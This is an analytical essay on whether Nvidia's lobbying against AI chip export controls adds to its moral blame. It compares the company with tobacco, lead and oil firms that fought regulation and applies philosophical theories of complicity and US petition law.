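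Shareholders can also put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting, though most such votes are only advisory. In 2023 Friends Fiduciary, a Quaker investment manager, proposed that Texas Instruments report on how it checks that customers do not misuse its chips, after investigators found the company's parts in Russian weapons. Most votes went against the proposal. A company can sometimes keep a proposal off the ballot if it concerns ordinary business. Walmart excluded a church's proposal about its sale of guns with high-capacity magazines, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that it could.

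Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017) argues that managers should pursue what shareholders want, if necessary by asking them to vote, and not simply the highest share price, because shareholders also care about things other than money. One of its examples is Walmart's sale of ammunition magazines. An investor who worries about mass shootings could give her dividend to a gun-control group, but it may be far cheaper to prevent the harm by not selling the magazines.

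A simple formula shows why this could matter for Nvidia. Suppose that refusing some sales would cost the company a profit of P and spare outsiders harm worth H. An investor who owns a fraction s of the company, and gives other people's interests a weight w compared with her own, should favour refusing if:

w × (H − (1 − s) × P) > s × P

The left side is her concern for others, including for the other shareholders' lost profit, and the right side is her own loss. For a small investor, s is almost zero, so the test becomes whether H is greater than P, however little weight she gives to others. Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026 came to about ten cents of revenue per share. If Nvidia had forgone those sales, someone with 100 shares would have lost less than $10 of profit.

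She might still vote for the sales, because she believes Huang's claim that American chips in China strengthen the United States or because she doesn't know how to estimate H. Fund managers also cast many small investors' votes for them. But unless someone has asked shareholders, an executive who says they want the sales is guessing.

### The rules of the game

The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known moral version of the defence in *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits* (1970). He argued that an executive is the owners' employee, and that an executive who spends their money on a social cause is in effect taxing them without having been elected. In Friedman's view, the executive should make as much money as possible within society's basic legal and ethical rules, and compete "without deception or fraud".

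Friedman's argument relies on a division of labour in which companies pursue profit and governments deal with the harm. It applies much less to a company that tries to change government policy. A company may tell the government that a rule is a bad one, because the government still decides. But if the company drafts the new rule and supplies most of the facts that the government relies on, it can no longer say that the rules are someone else's responsibility.

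Nvidia's open campaign against the AI Diffusion Rule fits Friedman's view well enough. Huang's denial that anyone was diverting chips does not, because it misled policymakers about facts they needed to set the rules. This holds even if the denial was only careless, since false information leads policymakers to the same bad decisions whether or not it was deliberate.

In *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014), the philosopher Joseph Heath argues that society tolerates hard competition for profit because it usually gives people better and cheaper goods. That justification does not apply when a company profits from a market failure, such as a cost that falls on people outside the sale. Heath therefore argues that companies should not oppose regulation meant to correct such failures, or seek protection from foreign competitors.

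If a licensed buyer lets an army or a weapons laboratory use its chips, neither Nvidia nor the buyer compensates everyone else for the danger. A control that reduces this danger corrects a market failure, and on Heath's view Nvidia should not fight it merely to protect its sales. The company may still argue that a particular control would not work, or would do more harm than good.

Heath's view gives less support to measures that mainly protect America's commercial lead. The GAIN AI Act was largely such a measure, so under Heath's standard Microsoft and Amazon would deserve at least as much criticism for supporting it as Nvidia would for opposing it.

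One could object that this standard is too strict for a company whose rivals ignore it. Heath takes competition seriously, and a small chipmaker that restrained itself alone might go out of business. But Nvidia could have stayed out of the fight over chip tracking without losing any customers to AMD, because the bill would have applied to both companies.

### Whom the duty excuses

Kenneth Goodpaster, in *Business Ethics and Stakeholder Analysis* (1991), applies to managers the old legal maxim that nobody can give what he does not have. Shareholders have no right to endanger strangers for money, so they cannot pass that right to the managers they hire. A trustee who manages money for orphans owes them a great deal, but he may not sell a car with bad brakes to increase their fund.

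The trustee's promise still matters when he is choosing between permissible options. He should not give the car to a stranger who would like it, although he could give away his own. Similarly, a duty to shareholders gives Nvidia's directors a good reason to accept sales that carry little risk, and not to pay for safety research that helps everyone. But it gives them no reason to expose people to a serious danger that the company has no right to impose, or to mislead Congress about such a danger.

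The defence is strongest for an outside director who asked hard questions, got honest answers and approved lawful sales that officials had also examined. It is weaker for a director who read about Megaspeed in the newspaper and asked nothing, because oversight is part of his duty to shareholders.

The defence is weakest for Huang, who owns more than 3% of Nvidia and so gains enormously from the sales. The events of November suggest that the board depends on him more than he does on it. He could have told the directors that Nvidia would support chip tracking and expected most of them to agree. Teter had less power, but as a lawyer he owed the company honest advice about its risks, and no duty to shareholders required him to speak for Chinese buyers on the H200 conditions.

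Nvidia itself has hardly any claim to this defence. Its directors and officers owe fiduciary duties to the company and its shareholders, but outsiders have no reason to accept those duties as an explanation for the company's conduct. If a chip that Nvidia should not have sold contributes to someone's death, the victim's family can fairly reply that the arrangement between Nvidia and its owners is not their concern.

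Most of a chipmaker's owners deserve little blame. A nurse whose pension fund holds Nvidia shares probably did not choose them and can't attend a board meeting. But the managers of the largest funds vote hundreds of millions of shares and can speak to directors privately. If they ask only about growth in China, they give the board reason to think its shareholders want nothing else.

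## How tobacco, lead and oil companies fought regulation

Tobacco, lead and oil companies fought regulation of their products for decades. Judges and historians have read thousands of their internal documents, so we know far more about what these companies believed than about what Nvidia believes. American courts have punished some of them for deceiving the public, but seldom for merely selling their products and almost never for lobbying.

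### The "open question" about smoking

In December 1953, as newspapers reported that tobacco tar had given mice cancer, the heads of the biggest American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to plan a response with the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. On 4 January 1954 the industry published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement that ran in more than 400 newspapers and was aimed at an estimated 43 million Americans, according to *TIRC Announced*, a document in a San Francisco tobacco archive. The companies said they believed their products were not injurious to health. In the text PBS reproduces, they also promised to fund research under "a scientist of unimpeachable integrity and national repute".

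Hill & Knowlton ran the new Tobacco Industry Research Committee from one floor below its own offices in the Empire State Building, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*. The committee later became the Council for Tobacco Research. Company lawyers directed some of its projects in order to get favourable results, which the industry then cited as independent findings. The Tobacco Institute, which spoke for the industry for four decades, cost the companies more than $600 million. A 2010 Department of Justice brief, *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, quotes an internal admission that the institute might face a finding that "we are making false or misleading statements to promote the sale of cigarettes".

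Scientists had not yet agreed in 1954 that smoking causes disease, but they had by 1964, when the US Surgeon General reported that it does. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, the trial ruling in the government's fraud case against the industry, Kessler (2006) acknowledged this but found that in the 1950s the companies were already denying a link they recognised in their own documents. An honest company could have said in 1954 that the evidence was worrying but incomplete, yet the industry went on calling the question open for more than forty years.

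The companies also tried to influence the rules directly. In 1964 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a warning that smoking may cause death from cancer. The industry lobbied Congress, which in 1965 chose a milder warning that smoking "may be hazardous" and barred the FTC until 1969 from requiring warnings in advertisements. Congress did not give the Food and Drug Administration power to regulate cigarettes until 2009.

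### "Light" cigarettes

From 1967 the FTC measured tar and nicotine with a machine that took a two-second, 35-millilitre puff every minute. Manufacturers lowered the readings partly by putting tiny holes in the filter, which let air into each puff. If half of each puff was air, a tar reading of 12 milligrams would fall to about 6.

Smokers often covered the holes with their fingers or lips, which the machine did not do. They also puffed more often, inhaled more deeply or smoked more cigarettes, because they were addicted to nicotine and each puff now gave them less of it. Researchers call this compensation, and a smoker who compensated fully took in as much tar as before.

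The companies knew by the early 1970s that low-tar cigarettes were unlikely to be healthier, according to evidence summarised in the appeal ruling in the same case, *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (D.C. Circuit, 2009). For some time they understood better than health officials did how smokers compensate for lower nicotine by inhaling more deeply or smoking more. Judge Kessler found that the companies designed light cigarettes to make this easier, and kept quiet about it while selling these brands as a healthier choice.

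R.J. Reynolds (2010) argued in its petition to the Supreme Court that "light" accurately summarised what the official test measured. The argument was weak because the company had not told smokers what the test left out. It was also inaccurate, because some light brands had higher tar readings than the same company's regular brands. People relied on the word when deciding whether to quit. HHS, the US health department, describes an Oregon case in which a woman switched to light cigarettes instead of quitting and died of lung cancer. A jury awarded $168,000 in compensation and $150 million in punitive damages, and a retrial reduced the punitive damages to $25 million.

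### The 1998 settlement and the fraud ruling

In 1998 the largest cigarette companies settled with 46 states seeking to recover the cost of treating smokers. The companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and to close the Tobacco Institute, the Council for Tobacco Research and the Center for Indoor Air Research. The last of these had funded studies of second-hand smoke while hiding its links to the industry. Two days after signing, the general counsel of one company, Lorillard, wrote to three others about a plan to bring the air research centre back. In 2000 Philip Morris began a research programme that used the centre's old offices, phone numbers and board.

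The federal government sued the tobacco companies in 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), which Congress had written to fight organised crime. After a nine-month trial, Judge Kessler ruled that the companies had run a fraud for more than fifty years. She found that they had lied about disease, addiction, nicotine levels, light cigarettes, marketing to young people and second-hand smoke, and had suppressed research and documents. But she also found that the government had failed to prove that the companies deliberately held back workable designs for less hazardous cigarettes.

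R.J. Reynolds objected that nobody had shown any individual saying something he believed to be false. The appeals judges doubted that combining what different employees knew could prove intent to defraud. But they upheld the ruling because the executives who made or approved the statements evidently knew about their companies' research. A similar case over Jensen Huang's 2025 denial that anyone was diverting chips would therefore probably need evidence of what Huang himself knew.

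RICO allowed Kessler only to prevent future fraud. The appeals court ruled in 2005 that she could not make the companies hand over past profits, and noted in 2009 that the law let judges stop fraudulent statements but not the sale of cigarettes. Kessler banned terms such as "light" and ordered the companies to publish corrections. After years of appeals, the corrections ran in newspapers and on television in 2017 and 2018, more than a decade after her order, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*.

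Kessler issued no order against one defendant, Liggett. This was partly because Liggett had admitted that smoking causes cancer and is addictive, restricted its advertising and helped the authorities in their cases against the other companies, and partly because it sold discount cigarettes with little advertising. Its cigarettes were still dangerous, so this is a rare case of a court treating two sellers of much the same product differently, partly because one had stopped deceiving people about it.

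### Leaded petrol

Tetraethyl lead stops petrol from igniting too early, which let carmakers build more powerful and efficient engines. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey formed the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation in 1924 to sell it. That October, lead fumes killed five workers at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey. Some cities banned leaded petrol, Ethyl suspended sales, and the Surgeon General called a conference for May 1925.

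Everyone there knew that concentrated lead was poisonous, but they disagreed about whether the small amounts in exhaust would harm the public. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, warned that lead would build up so gradually that leaded petrol would be in almost universal use before people noticed the harm. Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical adviser, argued that officials should not give up such a useful product because of opinions, and that critics should first show actual harm.

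A committee of experts then had about seven months to study some 250 Ohio workers, mainly drivers and garage hands. It found no good grounds for a ban, but recommended that the government keep studying the question as more people used the fuel. The government largely left that research to the industry. Kehoe's laboratory in Cincinnati, funded by Ethyl and its partners, was the leading authority on lead and health for the next four decades. Kehoe held that the body naturally contains lead and copes with it below a certain level.

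Jerome Nriagu's *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (1998) describes how Kehoe's rule lost influence. Kehoe had treated the lead levels of a polluted population as normal, but in 1965 Patterson, a geochemist, estimated that Americans carried about 100 times as much lead as people naturally would.

Kehoe's rule helps keep officials from banning good products just because somebody fears them, but it works badly when harm takes years to appear and the seller controls most of the research. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), the D.C. Circuit rejected the rule for fuel additives by five votes to four, holding that the Environmental Protection Agency could act against a significant risk without proof of actual harm. The average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than three-quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990, largely because they stopped burning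 leaded gasoline in their cars.

Ethyl fought the agency's regulation in court and, when it lost, had to obey it. The court did not punish the company for having sold leaded petrol or for having fought the rule.

### Lead paint

In 1904 an Australian physician, Lockhart Gibson, traced lead poisoning in children to the paint on their houses, and several European countries restricted white lead in paint before 1930. American manufacturers formed the Lead Industries Association in 1928. In *Deceit and Denial* (2002), the historians Gerald Markowitz and David Rosner describe how the association collected reports of poisoned children while promoting lead paint for homes. One member, National Lead, gave children colouring books that advertised its Dutch Boy paint. In the 1950s the association opposed mandatory warning labels and blamed the poisonings on slums and careless parents. The United States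 did not ban lead paint for household use until 1978.

Selling the paint had been legal, so later plaintiffs needed another basis for suing. In 2000 Santa Clara County began a case that ten California cities and counties eventually joined. They argued that the companies had created a public nuisance, a harm to the community that a court can order someone to remove. In 2014 a judge ordered Sherwin-Williams, NL Industries (formerly National Lead) and ConAgra, which had inherited a paint company's liabilities, to pay $1.15 billion to make homes safe. He cleared Atlantic Richfield and DuPont.

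In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), a California appeals court upheld the three companies' liability because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing the danger to children. Making the paint or failing to warn about it would not have been enough to make them liable. The court limited the order to houses built before 1951 because it found too little evidence that the companies had promoted the paint for home interiors after that. The companies settled in 2019 for $305 million.

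Other courts have been less willing to hold paint companies liable. In 2008 Rhode Island's Supreme Court threw out a jury's verdict against three manufacturers because they no longer controlled the paint once it was on people's walls. A chipmaker also loses control of an AI chip when a customer buys it, although location software may restore some of that control.

### Oil and the climate

The Global Climate Coalition, an alliance of American oil, coal, car and other companies and their trade associations, fought limits on greenhouse gases from 1989 until it closed in 2002. Its scientific advisers wrote in a 1995 draft that the basis for the greenhouse effect and for human influence on it was "well established and cannot be denied". The draft also rejected climate sceptics' main arguments, but the coalition left that part out of the version it distributed. In 1997 the coalition helped pay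 for a $13 million advertising campaign against the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to cut emissions.

The United States never ratified the treaty. In notes for a 2001 meeting with the coalition, the State Department wrote that President George W. Bush had rejected Kyoto partly because of the coalition's input. But the Senate had already voted 95 to 0 in 1997 against any climate treaty that spared developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. The coalition probably strengthened opposition that would have been powerful without it.

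Exxon belonged to the coalition and had its own climate scientists. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, *Science*, 2023) tested how accurate the company's forecasts were. It reviewed 32 internal documents and 72 scientific publications, and found 16 temperature projections in 12 of them, dating from 1977 to 2003. Exxon's scientists had built or run the models for 12 of the projections and had reported the other four from other sources.

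They first compared the warming per decade in each projection with what thermometers later recorded. This test is a little unfair to a good model, because a forecast can go wrong just by misjudging how much fuel people will burn. So they also compared how strongly temperature responded to carbon dioxide:

Change in forcing = 5.35 × ln(new CO₂ concentration ÷ old CO₂ concentration)

Implied response = 3.7 × change in temperature ÷ change in forcing

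Forcing is the extra heat the atmosphere traps, in watts per square metre. Doubling carbon dioxide produces a forcing of roughly 3.7. If a model has carbon dioxide rising by 20% and the temperature by 0.5°C, the forcing is 0.98 and the implied response is about 1.9°C per doubling. Supran and colleagues counted a projection as accurate if its difference from the observations was within the statistical uncertainty.

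By these tests, 63% to 83% of the projections were accurate. The average projected warming was 0.20°C per decade, give or take 0.04°C, about the same as in independent scientists' projections. The average skill score was 67% to 75%, so the typical error was between a quarter and a third of the error from forecasting no warming.

Supran and colleagues disclose that two of them have given expert input to some of the lawsuits against oil companies. That is a reason to check their work, but they used an established method and the documents are public. It is harder to judge how much an accurate forecast proves, because nobody in 1982 could be certain that it would come true. Exxon's scientists also published some of these projections in journals, so the company did not keep the science secret. But it can still be faulted for public statements that contradicted what its scientists had told it.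 In 1997, for example, its chief executive, Lee Raymond, told an audience in Beijing that the earth was cooler than it had been twenty years before.

### The climate lawsuits

Dozens of American states, cities and counties are suing oil companies. Exxon denies misleading anyone. In 2019 it won a trial in New York over what it told investors about the cost of future climate rules, but the judge said he was not absolving the company of responsibility for climate change. *New Documents Add to Evidence in Climate Deception Case Against ExxonMobil* (Kusnetz, 2026) reports that Massachusetts, in a separate case, recently filed documents that reveal new details of Exxon's internal deliberations.

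The most important case now is *Suncor v. Boulder County*, which the Supreme Court heard on 5 October 2026. Boulder, Colorado, wants Exxon and the Canadian company Suncor to help pay for local climate damage. The companies argue that only federal law can deal with pollution that crosses state borders. Boulder's lawyer, Kevin Russell, replied that the case was about deception, not emissions (Drugmand, 2026, *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court*).

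Justice Elena Kagan compared Boulder's claims with those against tobacco and opioid companies, but also suggested that its theory depended on the companies being responsible for excessive emissions. The doubt is reasonable, because Boulder has to show that lies about the climate led people to burn more fuel and that the extra fuel made the damage worse. Justice Samuel Alito has withdrawn from the case, and if the others split 4–4, Boulder can go ahead in the state courts, according to ABC News' *Justices divided over climate change case and liability for oil producers* (2026). The court may also decide that it is too early to rule.

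More than two dozen similar claims may depend on the Supreme Court's ruling in a climate deception case against oil companies (Kusnetz, 2026, *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*). Republicans in Congress have introduced bills to shield fossil fuel companies from such suits, but state courts are moving ahead. In July a Washington judge refused to dismiss a claim by Misti Leon, whose mother died of overheating in the 2021 heatwave (Yoder, 2026, *As climate lawsuits advance, the oil industry enters 'panic mode'*).

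On 2 November an Oregon judge let most of Multnomah County's suit for more than $51 billion proceed. The county's press release (Multnomah County, 2026) quotes her as saying that the companies' alleged misrepresentations and failures to warn form the "gravamen", or core, of the claims. On her reading, the alleged wrong is the deception, and emissions explain how it caused damage. The county still has to prove the deception at trial.

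### What the chip companies have in common with them

| | Tobacco | Lead | Oil | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private knowledge of harm | smoking causes disease and addiction | lead paint poisons children; long dispute over exhaust | fuel use warms the planet, with good forecasts of how fast | warning signs of smuggling; no known internal finding of catastrophic harm |
| Public denial | more than 40 years | several decades | mainly from the late 1980s to the 2000s | smuggling denied in 2025 and conceded in 2026 |
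| Design around a test | "light" cigarettes, with compensation concealed | none comparable | none comparable | H800 and H20, with the designs disclosed |
| Use of associations | false statements and research with hidden funding | promotion of paint, opposition to labels | doubt about science that its advisers accepted | doubt that tracking was feasible |
| Delay | 45 years from the 1964 report to the 2009 law | 51 years from the 1925 conference to the 1976 ruling on petrol | Kyoto never ratified | GAIN AI Act dropped in 2025; Chip Security Act pending for 19 months |

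The H20 most closely resembles the light cigarette. In both cases officials limited what they could easily measure, and engineers kept much of what the buyer wanted. But a BIS official could work out how well the H20 would run a model from the memory speed on its data sheet. Smokers and health officials had no comparable information about compensation, the way smokers inhale more to make up for lower nicotine, because the companies that understood it kept quiet.

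The chip industry has also used its trade association much more mildly. The doubts that the Semiconductor Industry Association raised about tracking were misleading at best, but nobody has shown that it paid for sham research or hid its funding. The cigarette companies agreed not to advertise their own brands as safer than the others, whereas Microsoft and Amazon openly backed a chip bill that Nvidia opposed.

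Nineteen months is a short delay compared with half a century, but an AI chip is most valuable for only a few years. A rule that arrives two years late therefore misses much of the useful life of the chips already sold.

The entry on Nvidia's private knowledge may change. Outsiders did not read most of the tobacco companies' files until the 1990s, or Exxon's climate memos until 2015. Investigators have questioned Nvidia's executives, but the public has seen few of the company's internal documents, so for now we can infer little from the lack of a damning memo.

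### How chips differ

Selling chips is much easier to defend than selling cigarettes. Chips do a great deal of good, such as helping to design medicines and forecast storms, and most buyers will never hurt anyone with them. Cigarettes give pleasure, but much of their appeal is relief from a craving that they cause. A chipmaker also has a better reason to oppose a rule, because a bad rule on chips would do the public more harm. Oil is the closest comparison, since it heated homes and moved food for a century. But its benefits do not excuse misleading people about its dangers, and the people suing Exxon do not need to prove that the world would have been better without petrol.

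The harm that people fear most from chips also hasn't happened. It would come from weapons that armies haven't designed and may never design, so nobody can count the victims as doctors could count smokers' deaths from lung cancer by 1964. A chip executive can therefore truthfully call the danger uncertain, which a cigarette executive could not do in 1980.

Leaded petrol in 1925 is the better parallel for this uncertainty. Its benefits were plain, while serious scientists disputed the predicted harm to the public. Letting sales continue was defensible on that evidence. The worse mistake was leaving the industry to do most of the research as use of the fuel spread. The equivalent for chips would be to allow exports without finding out where the chips go, or to rely on the sellers to report it. A chipmaker therefore has a special reason not to oppose measures that would only gather evidence,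 such as location checks, even if it has good arguments against a ban.

Cigarettes, lead paint and petrol also did their damage when customers used them as intended, whereas a chip helps to kill people only if somebody decides to use it that way. That person bears most of the blame. Opioid painkillers are closer to chips in this respect, because they help patients but become deadly when dealers divert them. In 2022 three American drug distributors finalised a settlement of up to $21 billion over claims that they had ignored suspicious orders. They did not admit wrongdoing, but the claims were about how they monitored their sales and did not depend on whether they intended any overdose. A chipmaker that ships to a customer despite obvious warning signs could face the same kind of complaint.

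Finally, honest experts disagree about the chip rules. Policy researchers at Brookings and CSIS criticised the AI Diffusion Rule for reasons that don't depend on Nvidia's lobbying. The cigarette companies, by contrast, had to pay for much of the doubt about smoking, and their own scientists did not share it. A chipmaker that takes a side in the debate over chip rules is therefore not doing what the Tobacco Institute did, though Huang's denial of smuggling comes closer to it.

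## Whether resisting rules adds to a supplier's blame

Suppose two suppliers sell the same chips to the same customers, but only one fights the rules. That supplier is more to blame if it deceives people, tries to defeat any rule that would work, or never seriously examines the danger. A supplier that honestly opposes a flawed rule is also answerable for the consequences, but it may have a good justification. Philosophers disagree about how the extra blame arises, and their theories of complicity imply different judgments about a campaign that fails.

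### Contributing to the harm

Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, argues that an accomplice always contributes causally to a wrong through another person. A man who hires a killer helps to cause the death, although it is the killer who kills. The help need not be decisive. Someone who lends a burglar tools is an accomplice if the tools helped, even if the burglar could have got in without them. If the tools made no difference to the burglar at all, the lender only tried to help, which may be wrong but isn't complicity.

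Gardner also discusses the arms dealer who says that if he did not sell the weapons, somebody else would. In Gardner's view, the dealer can use his rivals' sales as a justification only if he sells in order to prevent them, not if he sells for the money. Huang makes this kind of argument for selling in China when he says that American sales keep Huawei from taking over the market. It would justify the sales only if that is Nvidia's real reason for making them, and if Huawei's sales would do more harm than Nvidia's.

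On this theory, a campaign that succeeds in loosening a rule adds to a supplier's complicity, because the supplier has helped to cause any misuse of chips that the old rule would have kept from the buyer, including chips that its rivals sold. A campaign that fails adds nothing, because nobody got a chip as a result.

A supplier that stays silent can also be to blame. Gardner thinks merely failing to prevent another person's wrong can make someone an accomplice. Most people have an excuse, because they are badly placed to prevent it and do more good by watching their own conduct. But a leading chipmaker is unusually well placed to prevent smuggling. If it knows that location checks would work and says nothing while Congress debates them, it shares some responsibility for the chips that smugglers move in the meantime.

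### Taking part

Christopher Kutz's principle that taking part is enough for blame, even without making a difference, applies to accomplices in general, including members of a trade association. *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (Pauer-Studer 2018) retells his example of an engineer who designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that it also uses them to make land mines. He may disapprove of the mines, but he keeps working with the people who make them.

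An ordinary chip sale fits this principle badly, because the seller and the buyer are each pursuing their own business. Katz similarly doubts that customers join in a company's wrongs by buying from it. Lobbying fits much better, since companies often plan a campaign together. Each company is then accountable for the campaign's deceptions, even if the campaign fails or would have succeeded without that company's help. But joining others in misleading Congress does not make a company a partner in whatever a weapons laboratory later builds.

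Pauer-Studer objects that Kutz relies too much on what people can sincerely believe about themselves, since some people are very good at rationalising. She asks instead whether someone's description of his role makes sense, given the rules and aims of the practice he works in. Her theory concerns members of organisations, but her question is also useful to ask about Nvidia. Huang, its chief executive, told senators that the government sets policy and Nvidia complies. That would be a fair description of a company that simply accepted the rules, but it fits Nvidia poorly, because Huang lobbied for H200 sales and the company's general counsel presented Chinese buyers' edits to the licence conditions.

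### Adding up the blame

Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, treat blame for complicity as a matter of degree. They agree with Gardner that an accomplice has to contribute, but in a later summary, also called *On complicity and compromise* (2017), they accept contributions that are only potentially causal. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives their formula, which in words is:

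Blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility depends on whether the helper acted voluntarily, knew they were contributing, and knew the main act was wrong. Badness is how wrong that act was. Contribution covers how essential the help was, how close it was to the wrongful act, and whether the helper could have undone the help. Shared purpose is how far the helper wanted what the wrongdoer wanted.

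With invented numbers, the formula gives different results for a chipmaker that keeps quiet and one that fights the rules. Shared purpose is set to zero for both because neither wants the harm.

| Supplier | Responsibility | Badness | Contribution | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells and keeps quiet | 0.5 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Sells and campaigns, but fails | 0.6 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Sells and campaigns successfully | 0.6 | 10 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

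A company that campaigns against a rule bears slightly more responsibility than one that stays quiet, because it has to study why officials want the rule. After that, it can hardly claim that it never thought about the danger. The difference disappears if the quiet company has read the same documents.

Lepora and Goodin also distinguish essential help from help that would have been essential only if events had gone differently. Someone who smuggles a rifle past security for an assassin may be essential to the murder. A backup assassin who never fires is only potentially essential, but he still bears some blame. Nvidia's campaign against the GAIN AI Act may also have been only potentially essential, because the White House was lobbying against the bill too and might have defeated it alone.

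Contributing to a wrong can still be the right choice. Aid agencies sometimes have to let a warlord take supplies in order to feed the people he controls. Lepora, who has worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and Goodin think the agency should admit that it is helping the warlord and then argue that letting people starve would be worse. A chipmaker that blocks a remote shut-off could make a similar argument. Blocking it helps some smugglers, but may also keep a hacker from using it to disable a hospital.

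These theories mostly don't account for the difference between an honest campaign and a dishonest one. If both loosen the same rule by the same amount, they contribute equally to any later misuse of the chips. To explain why the dishonest campaign is worse, we have to ask what else is wrong with obstructing a rule.

### Removing a safeguard against every seller

A supplier that defeats a rule makes every seller's chips available to a dangerous customer, whereas selling to that customer adds only the supplier's own. A company that refuses a sale on its own may achieve little, because a rival can take the order, but a rule that binds all sellers solves that problem. The excuse that others would have sold the chips anyway is therefore weaker when the company using it helped defeat the rule that would have stopped them.

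This argument applies more strongly to a small chipmaker than to Nvidia. Suppose a rule would have kept 100,000 chips from a dangerous customer. A company with a tenth of the market would have sold 10,000 of them, so by defeating the rule it takes on some responsibility for the other 90,000. A company with nine-tenths of the market is already responsible for the 90,000 it sells itself, and defeating the rule adds some responsibility for only 10,000 more. An American chipmaker can still say that its customer might buy Chinese chips, since American rules don't bind Huawei, but that excuse is weak as long as Huawei makes so few chips.

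A lobbyist can reply that lawmakers make the decision. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that when someone acts freely and deliberately, we don't normally say that another person caused the act. Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, rejects this as a limit on blame. He compares two men. One asks a friend to kill his enemy and thinks there is a 60% chance that the friend will do it. The other builds a killing machine that works 60% of the time. He concludes that if the enemy dies, both men are liable on the same basis, although only the first acted through someone who was free to choose.

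So a lawmaker's freedom to choose doesn't automatically clear the lobbyist of blame. But unlike a hired killer, a lawmaker has the job of judging arguments, and a company that gives him honest ones is helping him do it. If he then makes a bad decision, most of the blame is his. A company that misled him can't use this defence, because it kept him from making an informed choice.

### Undermining just institutions

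In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that everyone has a natural duty to support and comply with just institutions, and to help create new ones if doing so is not too burdensome. People have this duty whether or not they have promised anything. If export licensing protects people fairly from a grave danger, a supplier that campaigns to weaken it merely for profit breaks the duty, even if the campaign fails and no harm follows. Conduct can therefore be wrong under Rawls's account without being wrong under Gardner's theory of complicity.

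Applying the duty to chips takes some work, because Rawls was writing about individuals and the basic institutions of a society, and a licensing office in the Commerce Department is neither. The people who run a chipmaker still have the duty at work, however. A harder problem is that export controls deny chips to innocent people who have no vote in the United States, so someone could reasonably doubt that the system is just.

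Even just institutions make bad rules. Rawls thought that citizens of a nearly just democracy should usually obey laws they consider unjust, within limits, but may argue against them as hard as they like. The AI Diffusion Rule gave India and Luxembourg the same cap, and a company that pointed this out was helping the government make better rules. The duty to support just institutions allows a company to hire a lobbyist who has a good argument, but not to evade a valid rule or use methods that make good rules harder to write.

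### Taking protection from people at risk

People who might die because a chip was misused have no contract with the company that made it. They can't inspect its customers, and after an attack they might never learn whose chips were used. They depend on public rules for protection, so they have their own complaint against a company that blocks such a rule.

An Alabama case, *Attorney General v. Tally* (1894), gives this complaint some legal support. A judge named Tally knew that his brothers-in-law were pursuing a man named Ross to kill him. When a relative of Ross sent a telegram to warn him, Tally told the operator by telegram not to deliver it. The brothers killed Ross. The court held that Tally was an accomplice if he had taken away even one chance of escape, whether or not Ross would have used it. Bazargan-Forward gives a similar example, in which a passer-by sees a bank robbery and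 distracts the police in an approaching patrol car. She counts as an accomplice even though the robbers never learn that she helped them.

Unlike Tally, who wanted Ross dead, and the passer-by, who wanted the robbery to succeed, chipmakers don't want the harm to happen. A closer comparison is a householder who persuades his town not to hire a night watchman. If a burglar later robs his neighbours, the strength of their complaint against him depends on why he objected. It is strong if he knew about earlier burglaries and cared only about his taxes, and weak if he had good reason to think that the watchman was a thief.

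Nvidia's engineers may be the only people who know that a proposed shut-off has a flaw an attacker could use. If they kept quiet for fear of seeming obstructive, the people at risk would be worse off. Nobody has a right to a safeguard that does not work or that endangers someone else more. The complaint against a company that resists a rule is strongest when the rule would have protected people at a reasonable cost and the company proposed no alternative.

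### Deceit and the right to petition

A company that deceives the public about its product makes it harder for others to judge the danger. False reassurance can also discourage people from looking for the evidence that would disprove it. Lawmakers who believed in 2025 that nobody was smuggling AI chips had less reason to track the chips, so they were less likely to find out they were wrong.

American law nevertheless protects much deceptive lobbying. In the early 1950s, railroads competing with truckers for long-distance freight in Pennsylvania hired a public relations firm, Carl Byoir, which produced attacks on the truckers and passed them off as the views of independent citizens' groups. When the governor vetoed a bill that would have allowed heavier loads on trucks, the truckers sued the railroads for conspiring to restrain trade. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the railroads in *Eastern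 Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight, Inc.* (1961).

The court reasoned that officials can represent people only if people are free to tell them what they want, and that the Bill of Rights protects the right to petition the government. It added that governments get much of the information they need from people who hope to gain from a law. The court called the deception of the public by both the railroads and the truckers "reprehensible", but held that antitrust law does not regulate political campaigns. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), it gave the same protection to companies and unions that lobby officials in the executive branch. Lawyers call this protection the Noerr-Pennington doctrine.

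The doctrine does not cover a sham campaign that pretends to seek a law but is really an attack on a competitor's business. According to MTSU, the Supreme Court decided in *California Motor Transport* (1972) that the right of petition does not necessarily protect companies that act together to keep others out of courts and agencies. *The exceptions to the immunity* quotes a remark in the same case that misrepresentations "condoned in the political arena" have no immunity in proceedings where officials judge a particular case. A licence application is closer to such a proceeding than to a debate in Congress, because officials decide about one buyer on facts the applicant supplies. Nvidia therefore has much more freedom to exaggerate a bill's faults than a customer's reliability.

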